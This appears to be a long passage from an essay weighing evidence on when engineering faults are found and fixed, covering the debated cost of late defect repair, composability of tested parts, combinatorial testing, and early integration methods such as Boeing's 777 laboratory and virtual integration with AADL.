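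Most writers rely on a small body of old data for the size of the increase. Menzies and colleagues searched for evidence and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related works. The book's curve came from data on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. The data points were never published, and for two of the four sources it isn't clear whether "cost" means hours of work or money. Menzies and colleagues found five later sources based on project data, though one seems to have been a survey of opinion.

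Menzies and colleagues also give an example of weak numbers being cited as evidence. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources as studies of the cost of software errors, but they found that only Boehm's book contained data from real projects. Four of the other sources were examples that writers had invented to illustrate the idea, and another was a pen-and-paper exercise.

Others besides Boehm have reported large ratios. At a series of workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM said that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they did not provide the raw data. In NASA data from what is now the Johnson Space Center, by contrast, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late.

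McConnell used a 1998 report from Hughes Aircraft to show that a requirements defect took 10 times as much effort to correct in system testing as in requirements analysis. Menzies and colleagues examined the same report's tables, which cover more than 66,000 defects, and concluded that the effort need not rise exponentially or even rise at every stage. Both readings could be correct, since effort can rise tenfold overall and still fall at some stages. But a tenfold rise by system testing is far below the SEI's range.

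### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 TSP projects from 2006 to 2014. They were looking for an effect large enough to deserve the rule's reputation, so they defined a repair as "very much" harder at stage *j* if it took more effort than the same kind of repair in all the earlier stages added together:

$$m_j > \sum_{i=1}^{j-1} m_i$$

Here *m* is the effort of a repair at a given stage. If repairs take 10 minutes in each of three stages, a repair in the fourth must take more than 30 minutes to meet the definition. The researchers also ran statistical tests that could detect smaller differences, though these tests excluded any difference too slight to matter in practice.

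The estimated time per defect is the total time a team spent on a review or test divided by the number of defects it found there. The table shows the median for defects introduced at three stages.

| Where the defect began | Minutes in the first review | Minutes in unit test | Minutes in integration test | Minutes in system test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
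| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The data show no increase close to a hundredfold. If the SEI's range applied to a requirements defect that takes 13 minutes to fix in review, the late repair would take between 65 and 217 hours, but the median in system testing was 24 minutes. At the 90th percentile of repair time, a requirements defect took 42 minutes in review and 126 minutes in system testing, three times as long. Across all combinations of stages, the only statistically significant increase was also threefold, for planning mistakes that developers found in unit testing.

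Repair times were highest in integration testing in every row of the table, and a requirements defect took about two and a half times as long to fix there as in review. Repair times varied so widely that the statistical tests could not distinguish these differences from chance, so a modest real increase could easily have gone undetected. For these projects, the results are much stronger evidence against a steep increase in repair time than against a gentle one.

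The data from Menzies and colleagues' projects also stop before delivery, whereas Boehm and Basili's hundredfold claim is about repairs after delivery. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older cost curves were already steep before delivery, rising about 40 times by acceptance testing in one widely copied chart and 100 times in another, so an increase that large should have been visible in their data. They are right about the charts, but their data still don't measure the cost of repairing software that customers are already using.

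### Whether a missile programme would look the same

Menzies and colleagues studied small projects. The median project had six people, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code, whereas the early version of THAAD took more than eight years. Banking, consumer applications and engineering design tools were among the most common types. There were also 19 aviation projects and 15 for medical devices, but only two for embedded systems (software built into a machine) and none labelled as defence.

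Menzies and colleagues accept that the cost of delay may still rise steeply in complex or safety-critical systems, and they make no claim about defence. They suggest that early mistakes in the basic design of something like an aircraft carrier may be too expensive to fix. The software for its radar displays or lifts could be easier to correct if the interfaces were well defined.

TSP itself may explain part of the result. Its teams review their work after each stage, so fewer early mistakes have time to spread. The SEI developed TSP and employed two of the four researchers, which they disclosed. The researchers argue at one point that TSP mainly helps teams monitor their work and couldn't eliminate such a widespread problem, but they later describe reducing risk as its primary purpose. If the later description is right, the data show how easy late repairs can be on a disciplined project,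 and delay might make repairs much harder on an undisciplined one.

Boehm's defenders could answer this study with an argument McConnell made 15 years earlier. He saw no sign that the cost of delay had changed, because code and tests depend on requirements whether a team delivers everything at once or in small releases. He also thought that small releases leave less time for work to build up on a mistake. Very little can build up in a 61-day project. On this view, Menzies and colleagues found a flat curve because their projects ended before it could steepen.

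In Perry and Stieg's study of AT&T, 22 per cent of the design and coding faults took six days or more to fix. They explained that a change one programmer could make easily takes much longer in a large project with a complex test laboratory. They also wrote that AT&T's internal cost data were consistent with Boehm's, but they did not publish those data.

The estimated cost of a defect depends at least as much on what the researcher counts as on the size of the project. The TSP figures cover developers' working time. For the drone's unit mismatch, that would be only the few minutes needed to correct the software. A programme manager would also count the damage and delay, and the resulting cost could be thousands of times higher and equally correct.

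Nichols, McHale and colleagues (2018) studied projects closer in scale to a weapon programme in *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows*. Their 35 TSP projects included five in avionics (aircraft electronics and software), which essentially the same team carried out one after another. The team had 30 to 48 people, its longest project lasted six years, and it logged 22,160 defects in all.

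Nichols and colleagues studied whether static analysis tools, which check code for mistakes without running it, are worth using. Quality improved modestly in all three participating organisations. In two of them, the tools also reduced total effort. In the third, total effort rose, although removing defects with the tools still took less effort than fixing them in system testing. These results are partly estimates, because the researchers used a model to work out what would have happened without the tools. They advised running the tools before system testing if the tests need expensive equipment. Otherwise, they saw advantages in running the tools afterwards. That would make little sense if every defect took vastly more effort to fix at each later stage.

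The best evidence about a large defence system comes from CCPDS-R, a missile defence project with about a million lines of code, which Walker Royce described in a 1998 book. The cost of fixing a defect rose only slowly during coding and testing, according to Menzies and colleagues, although design changes took about twice as much effort as other changes. Boehm attributed the slow rise to the developers' early work on the riskiest parts of the architecture. He and Basili cited the project as an example of how to confine most repairs to small, separate modules. CCPDS-R shows that late repairs need not be ruinously expensive in a large, critical system. But these were software repairs, and a missile seeker or an airframe is much harder to divide into parts that engineers can change separately.

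## Whether tests of the parts can predict the behaviour of the whole

Repairs to the CCPDS-R missile defence software were cheap partly because its developers had confined most of them to small, separate modules. Such separation can also make testing easier. If engineers know every way the parts affect one another, they may be able to predict how the whole will behave from tests of the parts.

A system is *composable* if engineers can infer its behaviour from tested parts and specified interfaces. This requires that each part behave in the assembled system as it did in its test, and that the specifications cover every interaction between the parts. The height sensor in the drone example met the first condition because it sent the same readings in flight as on the bench, but the drone failed the second because the interface document left out the unit of those readings.

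Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, says that unanticipated interactions cause most safety failures in systems built from components. Sometimes one part affects another by a route that the designers had not considered, as when one program overwrites another's memory. In other cases the designers know the route but don't anticipate what one part does to the other through it.

Rushby accepts that engineers can predict a system's behaviour from its parts most of the time. That is good enough for a laptop that occasionally freezes, but not for a car's brakes. He says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not their components.

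### Keeping the parts separate

On older aircraft, the autopilot and the flight management system ran on separate computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from calculating. Modern aircraft run many critical functions on shared computers and networks, so a fault in one function could disable another.

Aircraft makers guard against this by *partitioning* the shared equipment. A control program on each computer gives every function its own memory and its own share of processor time. Extra devices on the network limit when each component can transmit, so a faulty one can't block the others' transmissions. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby sets the strict standard that integration must not invalidate a property engineers have established for one part, even when other parts are faulty.

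Partitioning helps with the first condition for composability more than with the second. If a computer holds both secret and public data, its designers may let information pass from the secret side to the public side only through a program that removes sensitive details. Partitioning can ensure that no data bypasses this program, but not that the program removes the right details. Programs can also affect each other through the machine they control, as Rushby notes in *Compositional Certification*. If one program controls an aircraft's engines and another controls its flaps, both affect its speed, no matter how carefully the computer separates their memory.

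### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers can handle known interactions by writing down what each part assumes about the others. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, they show that part A has property *p* if its surroundings have property *q*, and that part B has *q* if its surroundings have *p*. Under certain technical conditions, they can conclude that A and B together have both properties.

In an invented example, a charger is guaranteed never to exceed 4.2 volts as long as the battery reports its voltage every second. The battery is guaranteed to report every second as long as the charger never exceeds 4.2 volts.

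The argument works if the charger starts below the limit, even though it looks circular. The battery then sends its first report, which allows the charger to stay below the limit for the next second. That allows the battery to send its second report, and so on, so neither part can be the first to violate its guarantee.

Now suppose the battery's processor is sometimes busy and repeats its last reading. The battery still sends a report every second, as guaranteed, but the charger receives an old reading of 4.1 volts and keeps raising the voltage past 4.2. Both parts had passed their tests, because the charger's testers used a simulated battery that always sent fresh readings. Nobody had written down that the charger needed fresh readings.

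Certifiers also need to know what a part will do when neighbouring parts fail. A report from the research institute SRI International on certifying aircraft software module by module therefore separates assumptions and guarantees for normal operation from those for abnormal cases. For instance, the charger's guarantee for abnormal cases could be that it switches itself off if the reports stop.

Rushby points out that people who develop general-purpose parts may know nothing about each other's work, so they would need luck or unusual foresight to write assumptions and guarantees that fit together. He suggests calculating the weakest assumptions under which a part can do its job. His example is a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors make the same calculation and a checker shuts the pair down if their results differ.

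The pair fails if both processors go wrong in the same way. To look for other weaknesses, Rushby uses a model checker, a program that searches a design for cases that violate a required property. Whenever it finds one, he adds an assumption that rules the case out and runs the search again. The design passes after he adds four assumptions.

In one of the cases, both processors work perfectly, but a faulty connection sends each a different wrong number, and the two numbers give the same answer. If the processors calculate squares and the correct input is 5, wrong inputs of 3 and −3 both give 9, so the checker approves 9 instead of 25. Rushby notes that analysts could easily miss this case if they simplified the calculation to "add one", because different inputs would then always give different answers.

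Engineers can remove this weakness by making each processor send its input to the checker along with its result. This change doesn't help if the connection sends the same wrong number to both processors. Anyone who uses the pair has to prevent that fault some other way.

### Secure systems that leak when joined

Some properties can be lost when engineers join two systems, even if each system provably has them. Daryl McCullough studied this problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). The systems he studied handle both secret and public data, and their public users should learn nothing about the secret inputs.

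Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* gives the simple example of a device that combines two secret inputs, each a 0 or a 1, with a random bit. Its public output is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. It also sends the random bit to a secret output. Because the random bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the public output is too, whatever the secrets are, so public users learn nothing about them.

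Now someone connects the secret output to the second secret input. If *a* is the first secret input, *r* is the random bit and ⊕ stands for the odd-or-even rule, the random bit enters the calculation twice and cancels out:

$$a \oplus r \oplus r = a$$

The public output now reveals the first secret, even though the new wire seems harmless because it only carries secret data from one secret connection to another. If we replace the wire with a relay that passes secret data only to secret users, we have two systems that are each secure alone but leak when joined.

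The device was secure only if its second input was independent of its random bit. This resembles the charger's hidden assumption, but security of this kind is harder to check. An engineer can check whether a single run of the charger exceeded 4.2 volts. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, explains that many security properties depend on what else the system could have done, so they are not properties of a single run. Suppose a specification lets a system show the public any digit from 0 to 9. A system that picks the digit at random and one that always shows the last digit of a secret number both meet the specification, but the second reveals part of the secret.

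McCullough's result does not mean that security is always lost. McLean found that the properties he studied generally survived when two systems ran side by side, or when one passed data to the other without receiving any back. The main difficulty was feedback, where data also returns to the first system. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that one such property, noninterference, survives when systems are joined without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it with feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described another property, restrictiveness, that a group of joined systems has whenever each member has it.

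Designers can therefore choose properties that still hold when parts are combined, but the choice may limit what they can build. McLean recommended a simple and strong property called separability, which suits only systems where public activity cannot affect secret activity. Feedback is also hard to avoid. Ross Anderson calls it "pervasive" in real life, and a thermostat cannot work without it.

### Counting parts and interfaces

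Even if engineers can specify every interaction in principle, there may be too many to get right. A simple calculation shows when interfaces become the larger source of faults. Suppose each part has a 1 per cent chance of a fault and each interface between two parts has a 0.1 per cent chance. If every pair of parts interacts, a system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interfaces, and the expected numbers of faults are:

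$$\text{part faults} = 0.01n \qquad \text{interface faults} = 0.001 \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

In a different design, each part interacts with only four neighbours. Two parts share each interface, so the system has 2*n* interfaces and 0.002*n* expected interface faults.

| Parts | Expected part faults | Expected interface faults if every pair interacts | Expected interface faults with four neighbours each |
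|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.02 |
| 21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.042 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.225 | 0.1 |

If every pair of parts interacts, interface faults are as common as part faults in a system of 21 parts and more than twice as common in one of 50. If each part interacts with only four neighbours, part faults outnumber interface faults by five to one, however many parts the system has. On these numbers, whether the interaction view or the component-testing view is right depends on the system's architecture.

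The size of the system matters only because it limits how many neighbours a part can have. With these probabilities, the two kinds of fault are equally common when each part has 20 neighbours, whether the system has 21 parts or 21,000. Partitioning is valuable partly because it can turn a design in which any program may disturb any other into one with far fewer interfaces.

The calculation is very simplified. The probabilities are invented and are the same for every part and every interface, whereas a real part with 20 neighbours is probably more complicated than one with four. The calculation also leaves out faults that involve three or more parts and treats all faults as equally serious.

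It also counts faults before any testing. If component tests removed nine-tenths of the part faults and none of the interface faults, twice as many interface faults as part faults would remain, even if each part had only four neighbours.

### How many conditions must coincide

Testers would be unlikely to find a fault before use if it caused a failure only when many unusual conditions coincided. Researchers at the US standards agency NIST have studied how many conditions must coincide to cause real failures. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a failure that required two conditions, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow rate below 2.2 litres per minute.

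*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier findings on medical devices, a web browser and a web server. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* adds results for network security software and a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than a given number of conditions to occur.

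| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA data system | Network security | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | Not reported |
| Up to 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| Up to 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| Up to 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| Up to 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Up to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

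No failure needed more than six conditions. The collision-avoidance figures are somewhat artificial, because researchers had planted those faults. The medical figures come from product recalls, and only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices included enough information to count the conditions.

The table can't show what share of faults arose between parts, because its conditions are usually input values or settings, not parts. A mismatch between two parts may need only one condition, even though a failure within a single part may need two. Kuhn and colleagues count the Ariane 5 accident among the failures with very few conditions, since it required only a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4's.

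Two-thirds of the medical failures had a single trigger, so testers could in principle have caused them without combining unusual inputs. This gives some support to the view that earlier tests could catch most late failures, although testers would still have needed to choose the right value and recognise that the result was wrong.

### Testing pairs and larger combinations

Testers can apply these findings through *combinatorial testing*, which covers every combination of a chosen number of values. The most common form, *pairwise testing*, covers every pair. NIST gives the example of a program that must work with three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. There are 72 possible platforms, but 10 tests are enough to try every pair of components together, because each test includes 10 pairs.

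The savings are much greater in larger systems. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, describe a control system with 20 sensors, each with 10 possible values. Testing every possible combination would take billions of years, but 180 tests cover all the pairs. In general, the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to

$$v^t \log n$$

where *n* is the number of variables, *v* is the number of values each can take and *t* is the number of variables in each combination. Larger combinations therefore cost far more than extra variables. For 20 variables with five values each, covering every combination of three took 444 tests, and covering every combination of four took 3,019. Increasing the number of variables to 30 raised the second figure only to 3,749.

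Pairwise tests take little effort, but they can miss many faults. They found 53 per cent of the faults planted in the collision-avoidance module, whereas tests of combinations of up to five values found them all. Kuhn and colleagues also cite a study of planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, in which pairwise tests found more than 80 per cent of two classes of planning errors, but only about half of the faults in the interface and in the planning engine.

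NIST now states in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that testing all combinations of four to six values can give very strong assurance, though it does not guarantee finding every defect. The evidence comes from failures that people had noticed and explained, so it may underrepresent failures with rarer triggers. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded Software Applications* (2020) reported results on train-control software that suggested faults may depend on larger combinations than earlier studies had found, and that testing combinations of four might not be enough.

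The trains' software depends on timing and continuous quantities as well as settings. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that combinatorial testing may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events. To test a continuous quantity such as pressure, engineers also have to divide it into a few ranges and assume the software treats every value in a range alike.

Another difficulty is knowing what the correct result of each test should be. For the collision-avoidance module, the researchers wrote a formal model of the correct behaviour, which took time and expertise. They could then generate and run 17,000 tests in a few minutes.

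### What a test of the whole leaves out

A test of the assembled system uses the real parts, but it covers very little of what the system can do. The 20 sensors with 10 values each have 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations, so 300 tests would cover about three in every billion billion. Combinatorial testing makes better use of a small number of tests, but testers must be able to set each input. It also becomes impractical when each test is expensive. Researchers can run 17,000 tests on a software module, but an army could not launch 17,000 missiles to test a design.

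Testers can also give a single part extreme inputs that the rest of the system would rarely produce. With a simulated height sensor, they could cut off the drone's readings at a hundred different moments during a landing without breaking anything, whereas each of those tests on the assembled drone would risk a crash.

Tests of the whole system are also poor at locating faults. If one test of the 20-sensor system fails, the trigger could be any of 20 single values, 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, or a larger combination. Engineers can usually rule out any combination that also occurred in a passing test. But NIST warns that testers who cannot see the source code will usually be left with many possible causes, and may need substantial further testing to find the right one. When a component fails a test on its own, engineers only have to search that component and the test equipment.

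## Whether integrating earlier brings discovery forward

Engineers can join a few parts and test them together before the whole system is assembled. This tests some of the interactions and leaves fewer possible causes to check when something goes wrong. If failures appear late partly because parts are joined late, joining them earlier should also reveal failures sooner.

Engineers have tried four main ways of integrating earlier: assembling the system in a laboratory, building the real system in small steps, merging software every day, and checking a model of the system before any parts exist. To show that one of these methods finds faults earlier, we would need to know when engineers found each fault and when they would have found it without the method. Most of the evidence covers only when they found it.

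### Boeing's "airplane zero"

Boeing used to connect all the systems of a new airliner for the first time on the first aircraft it built. *Testing Boeing's 777* (Lapin, 1995), written with help from Boeing staff, describes Boeing's move away from this practice. One of those staff, Art Fanning, recalled discovering mismatches such as an interface with two connections on one side and three on the other. The engineers knew what needed fixing but had no time to fix it before the first delivery. According to GAO, when United Airlines received the 747-400 in 1990, Boeing had to assign 300 engineers to problems that testing had missed.

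Boeing built an integration laboratory in Seattle for the 777. Site preparation and construction cost $139 million, and the test equipment was worth about $250 million. Most of its 70 test systems each checked one group of equipment, but six connected equipment from across the aircraft. The most complete, which the staff called "airplane zero", contained more than 100 of the 777's electronic boxes and 900 of its 1,200 wiring bundles. Test pilots flew it from the cockpit while computers simulated the weather, the runway and the aircraft's behaviour in flight.

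The engineers joined the systems in stages.

| Dates | What the engineers did | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 1993 | Checked the first production set of wiring | More than 100 |
| October to November 1993 | Switched on the real systems together | No figure given |
| November to December 1993 | Let suppliers test their systems with factory equipment | No figure given |
| January to March 1994 | Tested how the joined systems worked | More than 650 |
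| April to June 1994 | Caused faults on purpose and ran emergency procedures | No figure given |

The 777 first flew on 12 June 1994, so Boeing found at least 750 problems before flight tests began. Under its old approach, it would have had to find many of them on a real aircraft. This is good evidence that the laboratory brought discovery forward, but Lapin does not say how many of the problems could be found only by connecting systems. Suppliers could presumably have found some of the wiring faults by testing the cables alone.

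GAO reported that flight tests of the Boeing 777 still revealed new problems, but not enough to cause serious disruption. Boeing's engineers could test a fix in the laboratory before installing it on the aircraft. GAO took this account from Boeing officials and didn't count the problems found in flight, so readers can't compare the 777 with earlier airliners on that measure.

The best-known figure about the 777 is weak evidence for the laboratory, because GAO gave two different explanations for it. In its summary, GAO wrote that Boeing's testing approach had reduced "change, error, and rework" by more than 60 per cent. In its detailed account, it credited the same reduction, compared with "previous practices", to the three-dimensional design software that replaced Boeing's paper drawings and physical mock-ups. The figure could still support earlier integration of another kind, because designers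 used the software to check whether parts would fit together before anyone made them.

A regulator's decision is more independent evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration normally wanted about two years of airline service before approving a twin-engined aircraft for long ocean crossings, but it approved the 777 from the first delivery on the basis of test results. However, those results came from Boeing's whole test programme, and the laboratory was one part of it.

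### Comparing both sides of an interface on paper

Boeing also looked for mismatches without connecting any equipment. The 777 had 79 systems containing software, from suppliers around the world. Pehrson's *Software Development for the Boeing 777* describes how Boeing put the interface definitions for all these systems into one database, which covered more than 40,000 items of digital data and 3,000 analogue signals. A program then compared each sender's definition of an item with the receiver's.

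In the first two months, the comparison revealed more than 50,000 discrepancies. Boeing's staff prioritized correcting them and cut the number to 3,000 within two months. A similar comparison could have revealed the drone's confusion between feet and metres if both companies had recorded their units.

The 50,000 figure counts discrepancies, not faults that would otherwise have reached the aircraft. There were more discrepancies than signals, perhaps because several systems could use the same signal, and the designs were still changing. Pehrson, who managed software engineering at Boeing, does not say how many would have caused a failure, but he credits the database with helping Boeing integrate the systems successfully in the laboratory and on the aircraft.

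The database could not reveal a mistake that both sides shared, so Boeing's engineers also reviewed the specifications by hand. They checked each system alone, then the interfaces of the most important systems, and finally the functions that needed several systems to work together. Each time, they considered what would happen if something failed.

Boeing also froze the interface definitions at planned intervals, which it called "block points", each supporting a particular set of functions. The laboratory could integrate systems that had reached the same block point while their suppliers continued to work on later functions.

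### Building in small steps

The US Navy's Aegis programme is a famous example of building a real system this way. Aegis combines a warship's radar, computers and missiles to defend against air attack. Rear Admiral Wayne Meyer, who led its development, had the motto "build a little, test a little, learn a lot". In the 1970s, his engineers installed a prototype radar with one face, instead of the final four, on a test ship, the Norton Sound. They also assembled the combat system at a site on land in New Jersey before installing it on the first Aegis cruiser, the Ticonderoga, which entered service in 1983.

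With a single radar face, the engineers could test whether the radar worked with the computers and missiles at sea before having to make four faces work together. But the Navy did not build a second Aegis all at once for comparison. Meyer also led the programme for more than a decade, which is unusual in defence, so its success may owe as much to stable leadership as to his motto. The small steps did not make the programme quick either, since the first cruiser came roughly a decade after the first sea trials.

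Software teams can use much smaller steps. In *continuous integration*, programmers merge their changes into a shared copy of the program at least once a day, and a server rebuilds it and runs automated tests after each merge. Suppose ten programmers work separately for 60 days and then combine their code. If the result doesn't work, the cause could be anywhere in 600 days of work. If they instead merge every day, and yesterday's version passed the tests that fail today, they have at most ten days of work to search.

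Vasilescu and colleagues (2015), in *Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub*, looked for these benefits in a large sample of open-source projects. They found that teams using continuous integration accepted more contributions without an observable loss of quality, and that their core developers discovered more bugs. We would expect this if continuous integration brings discovery forward. However, the researchers did not randomly assign projects to use the method, and teams that choose it may be better organised or may look harder for bugs.

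Continuous integration also depends on realistic automated tests. If a team tests its program against a simulated sensor that reports height in metres, it can merge its code every day for two years without learning that the real sensor reports feet. Hardware teams also can't integrate daily, because they can't rebuild an aircraft overnight.

### Checking a model before the parts exist

In *virtual integration*, engineers combine descriptions of a system's parts and use software to check for conflicts. The descriptions must be precise enough for the software to interpret. The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is an aerospace standard for writing them. Engineers use it to describe programs, processors, networks and physical devices, and the connections between them. They can also specify properties such as a device's weight or a program's running time.

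Boeing, Airbus, Lockheed Martin and other organisations chose AADL for a joint programme called System Architecture Virtual Integration (SAVI), which aimed to "integrate then build". Feiler, Hansson and colleagues (2009) describe its first demonstration in *System Architecture Virtual Integration*. The aircraft maker writes a rough model of the aircraft and gives each supplier a specification for its part. The suppliers send back more detailed models. The aircraft maker combines these, runs the checks, and repeats the process as the designs develop.

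Some of the checks are simple sums that show, for example, whether the parts together weigh too much or need more electricity than the generators can supply. Others compare the two ends of a connection to find mismatched units, data representations or communication protocols. The software can also check whether the processors can handle their workload and calculate how long data takes to pass through several subsystems.

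*Applying ACVIP for Verification by Analysis during Airworthiness Qualification* (Hudak, 2023) gives the example of an Army requirement that the most important flight information reach the pilot's display within 100 milliseconds. In a hypothetical design, the sensor needs 20 milliseconds, the network 10, the computer 40 and the display 20, for a total of 90, which meets the requirement. A later model adds the computer's schedule, under which data may wait up to 25 milliseconds for the program's next turn to run. The worst case is now 115 milliseconds, which is over the limit, and the engineers find this out before anyone buys a computer.

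The first calculation passed only on the assumption that data would never have to wait. Hudak warns that analysts may also ignore faults, cyberattacks, or programs that block each other indefinitely. He recommends testing such assumptions with other analyses, because a timing check can't show whether they are true. A virtual test therefore has the same weakness as a component test with simulated neighbours, since both depend on what people knew when they wrote the description.

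The SAVI partners, with staff in the United States, France and Britain, built and analysed their model aircraft in two months and concluded that the concept was sound. Their demonstration showed that companies could exchange and check models in this way, but did not measure how many faults the method would keep out of a real aircraft.

### A forecast that became an outcome

Supporters of SAVI often quote a saving of 26.1 per cent. The calculation, which dates from about 2011, appears in Hansson, Helton and Feiler (2020), *ROI Analysis of the System Architecture Virtual Integration Initiative*. They put the cost of developing an aircraft system with 27 million lines of software at $9.176 billion. They then estimated that engineers could avoid $2.391 billion of this by finding requirements errors earlier and so having less work to redo:

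$$\frac{2.391}{9.176} \approx 26.1\%$$

Both amounts are estimates, and no project had built the same system both with and without virtual integration. Hansson and colleagues describe their assumptions as conservative. But in Feiler's 2018 slides, rework after unit testing makes up about half the cost of a system, or about $4.6 billion here. To save $2.391 billion, virtual integration would have to eliminate just over half of that rework. The saving also depends on how much more a late repair costs than an early one, which researchers dispute.

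When the SEI announced a podcast interview with Feiler about the study, it described the 26.1 per cent as savings "realized" by using the method (SEI, 2018). A listener could easily have concluded that an aircraft maker had already saved the money.

Two of the SEI's own researchers, Schenker and Hugues, were later much more cautious. In *You Can't Wait for ROI to Justify Model-Based Design and Analysis* (2023), they support virtual integration but write that it is "very difficult to make claims" about its financial return, and they would be wary of anyone who made such claims. A fair trial would need two similar teams to build the same system, and in defence about five years can pass between the early design work and integration. One team would also be learning a new method, and the faults that method prevented would never appear in the records.

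Schenker and Hugues suggest that, instead of running a trial, companies review the late faults of a finished project and judge which ones a model could have prevented. This would be cheaper, but the reviewers would already know what had gone wrong. Schenker and Hugues accept that the decision to use models may need "a leap of faith".

### The Army's shadow trial

The US Army came closer to a real test when it ran virtual integration alongside an actual software project. *Joint Common Architecture (JCA) Demonstration Architecture Centric Virtual Integration Process (ACVIP) Shadow* (Boydston, Feiler and colleagues, 2023), first presented in 2015, describes the trial. Honeywell and a team from Sikorsky and Boeing each developed a component to combine data from different sensors. Another team was to integrate the component into a system that warns helicopter pilots of threats and obstacles.

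A separate group of analysts modelled the component and the surrounding system in AADL. The Army tightly controlled communication between the analysts and the developers so that neither group would learn about problems from the other. It could then compare what the analysts predicted with what the developers found.

The analysts reported about 85 findings, 70 from studying the requirements and 15 from studying timing. The requirements did not specify how old the data could be before the system should stop relying on it. The component and the surrounding system used inconsistent ranges for threats, so it was unclear how alerts would work. The analysts also calculated that a critical data flow could barely meet its time limit even in the best case.

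The developers had found some of the same problems themselves. The integration team confirmed several findings but dismissed others, because it had already changed the requirements without the analysts' knowledge. Several more still needed integration tests. Without a final count, nobody can say what proportion of the 85 were real problems that the developers would otherwise have found late.

Boydston and colleagues concluded that a real programme could have corrected these issues before asking companies to bid, which might have saved time or money, though they had not yet compared the costs and benefits. The four were hardly neutral, since they included the language's lead architect, the developer of its predecessor and the chair of AADL. But they described the method as in its infancy and reported problems with their own tools.

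They also found many defects while writing the model, before running any automated checks. Turning a vague document into a precise model forced them to notice when two passages contradicted each other. This suggests that much of the benefit may come from careful reading. One could test this by giving another group of experts the same documents and the same number of hours, but no modelling language.

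The developers also had difficulty with a model, which the Army had used to communicate most of its requirements to them. *Joint Common Architecture Demonstration Lessons Learned*, written from the Sikorsky and Boeing perspective (2015), calls this approach "partially successful" and says it needed significantly more detail than the government first provided.

A later Army demonstration, called Capstone, gave further evidence of the problem. Many participants ran into integration errors because interface definitions were incomplete or misunderstood, according to *ACVIP Reduces Risk to Aviation MOSA* (Lewis, Smith and colleagues, 2023). Lewis and colleagues argue that AADL would help, but the demonstration gave no evidence that it would. The Army had not published the demonstration's results when they wrote.

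### When early integration misleads

A laboratory or model is useful only if it behaves like the real system in the ways that matter. The Ariane 5 flight simulations did not, because they left out the real inertial units. In such cases, early integration can make matters worse because managers may take a successful simulation as a reason to skip a later test with the real equipment.

Boeing officials told GAO that their extensive data from earlier aircraft was essential to the 777 laboratory. Engineers could check much of their simulation against how real airliners had behaved. Designers of a new kind of missile or spacecraft have less data to check against, so their laboratory is likely to be least accurate where they most need it.

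Models can miss problems too. The Army's analysts knew nothing about the internal design of several sensors and the display, so they treated each one as a "black box" and assumed it would send and receive data at the specified times. If a sensor was slower than its specification, their model would not have shown it.

Engineers can also join parts too early. GAO pointed out that they learn little from a test if the hardware and software are not yet compatible. An immature part may fail for reasons unrelated to the parts around it, while other teams wait to use the laboratory. Boeing limited this risk by keeping immature technology off the 777. For example, it tested a light aluminium-lithium alloy and decided it was not ready.

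Boeing had also finished more of the design. It released 90 per cent of the 777's engineering drawings about 14 months before flight testing began, whereas on earlier aircraft it had generally not reached that point until flight testing started. Boeing could join the parts early because it had already designed and tested many of them properly, so the laboratory's success gives some support to people who blame late failures on poor component tests or early decisions.

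### How far US programmes have adopted these methods

Congress's defence laws for fiscal years 2017 and 2021 required the Pentagon to use modular designs, which should make parts easier to join and replace. The 2021 law also calls for interface documents that explain what each piece of data means. With such a document, the drone's designers would have known whether the height was in feet or metres.

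Practice has changed more slowly. Schenker and Hugues wrote in 2023 that most of the defence contractors they had observed were not using models to find out early whether a system's computers and networks could handle their workload. Some did the analysis without a model or let the model fall out of date. Many organisations designed their systems outside the modelling software and entered the results afterwards. These organisations were using digital models, but a model made after the design can't help engineers avoid mistakes in that design.

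Contractors have a financial reason to hesitate, because they have to pay for a model at the start, which leaves less effort for when the real equipment arrives in the laboratory. Schenker and Hugues admit that better design costs more, but they expect it to save money later by reducing rework.

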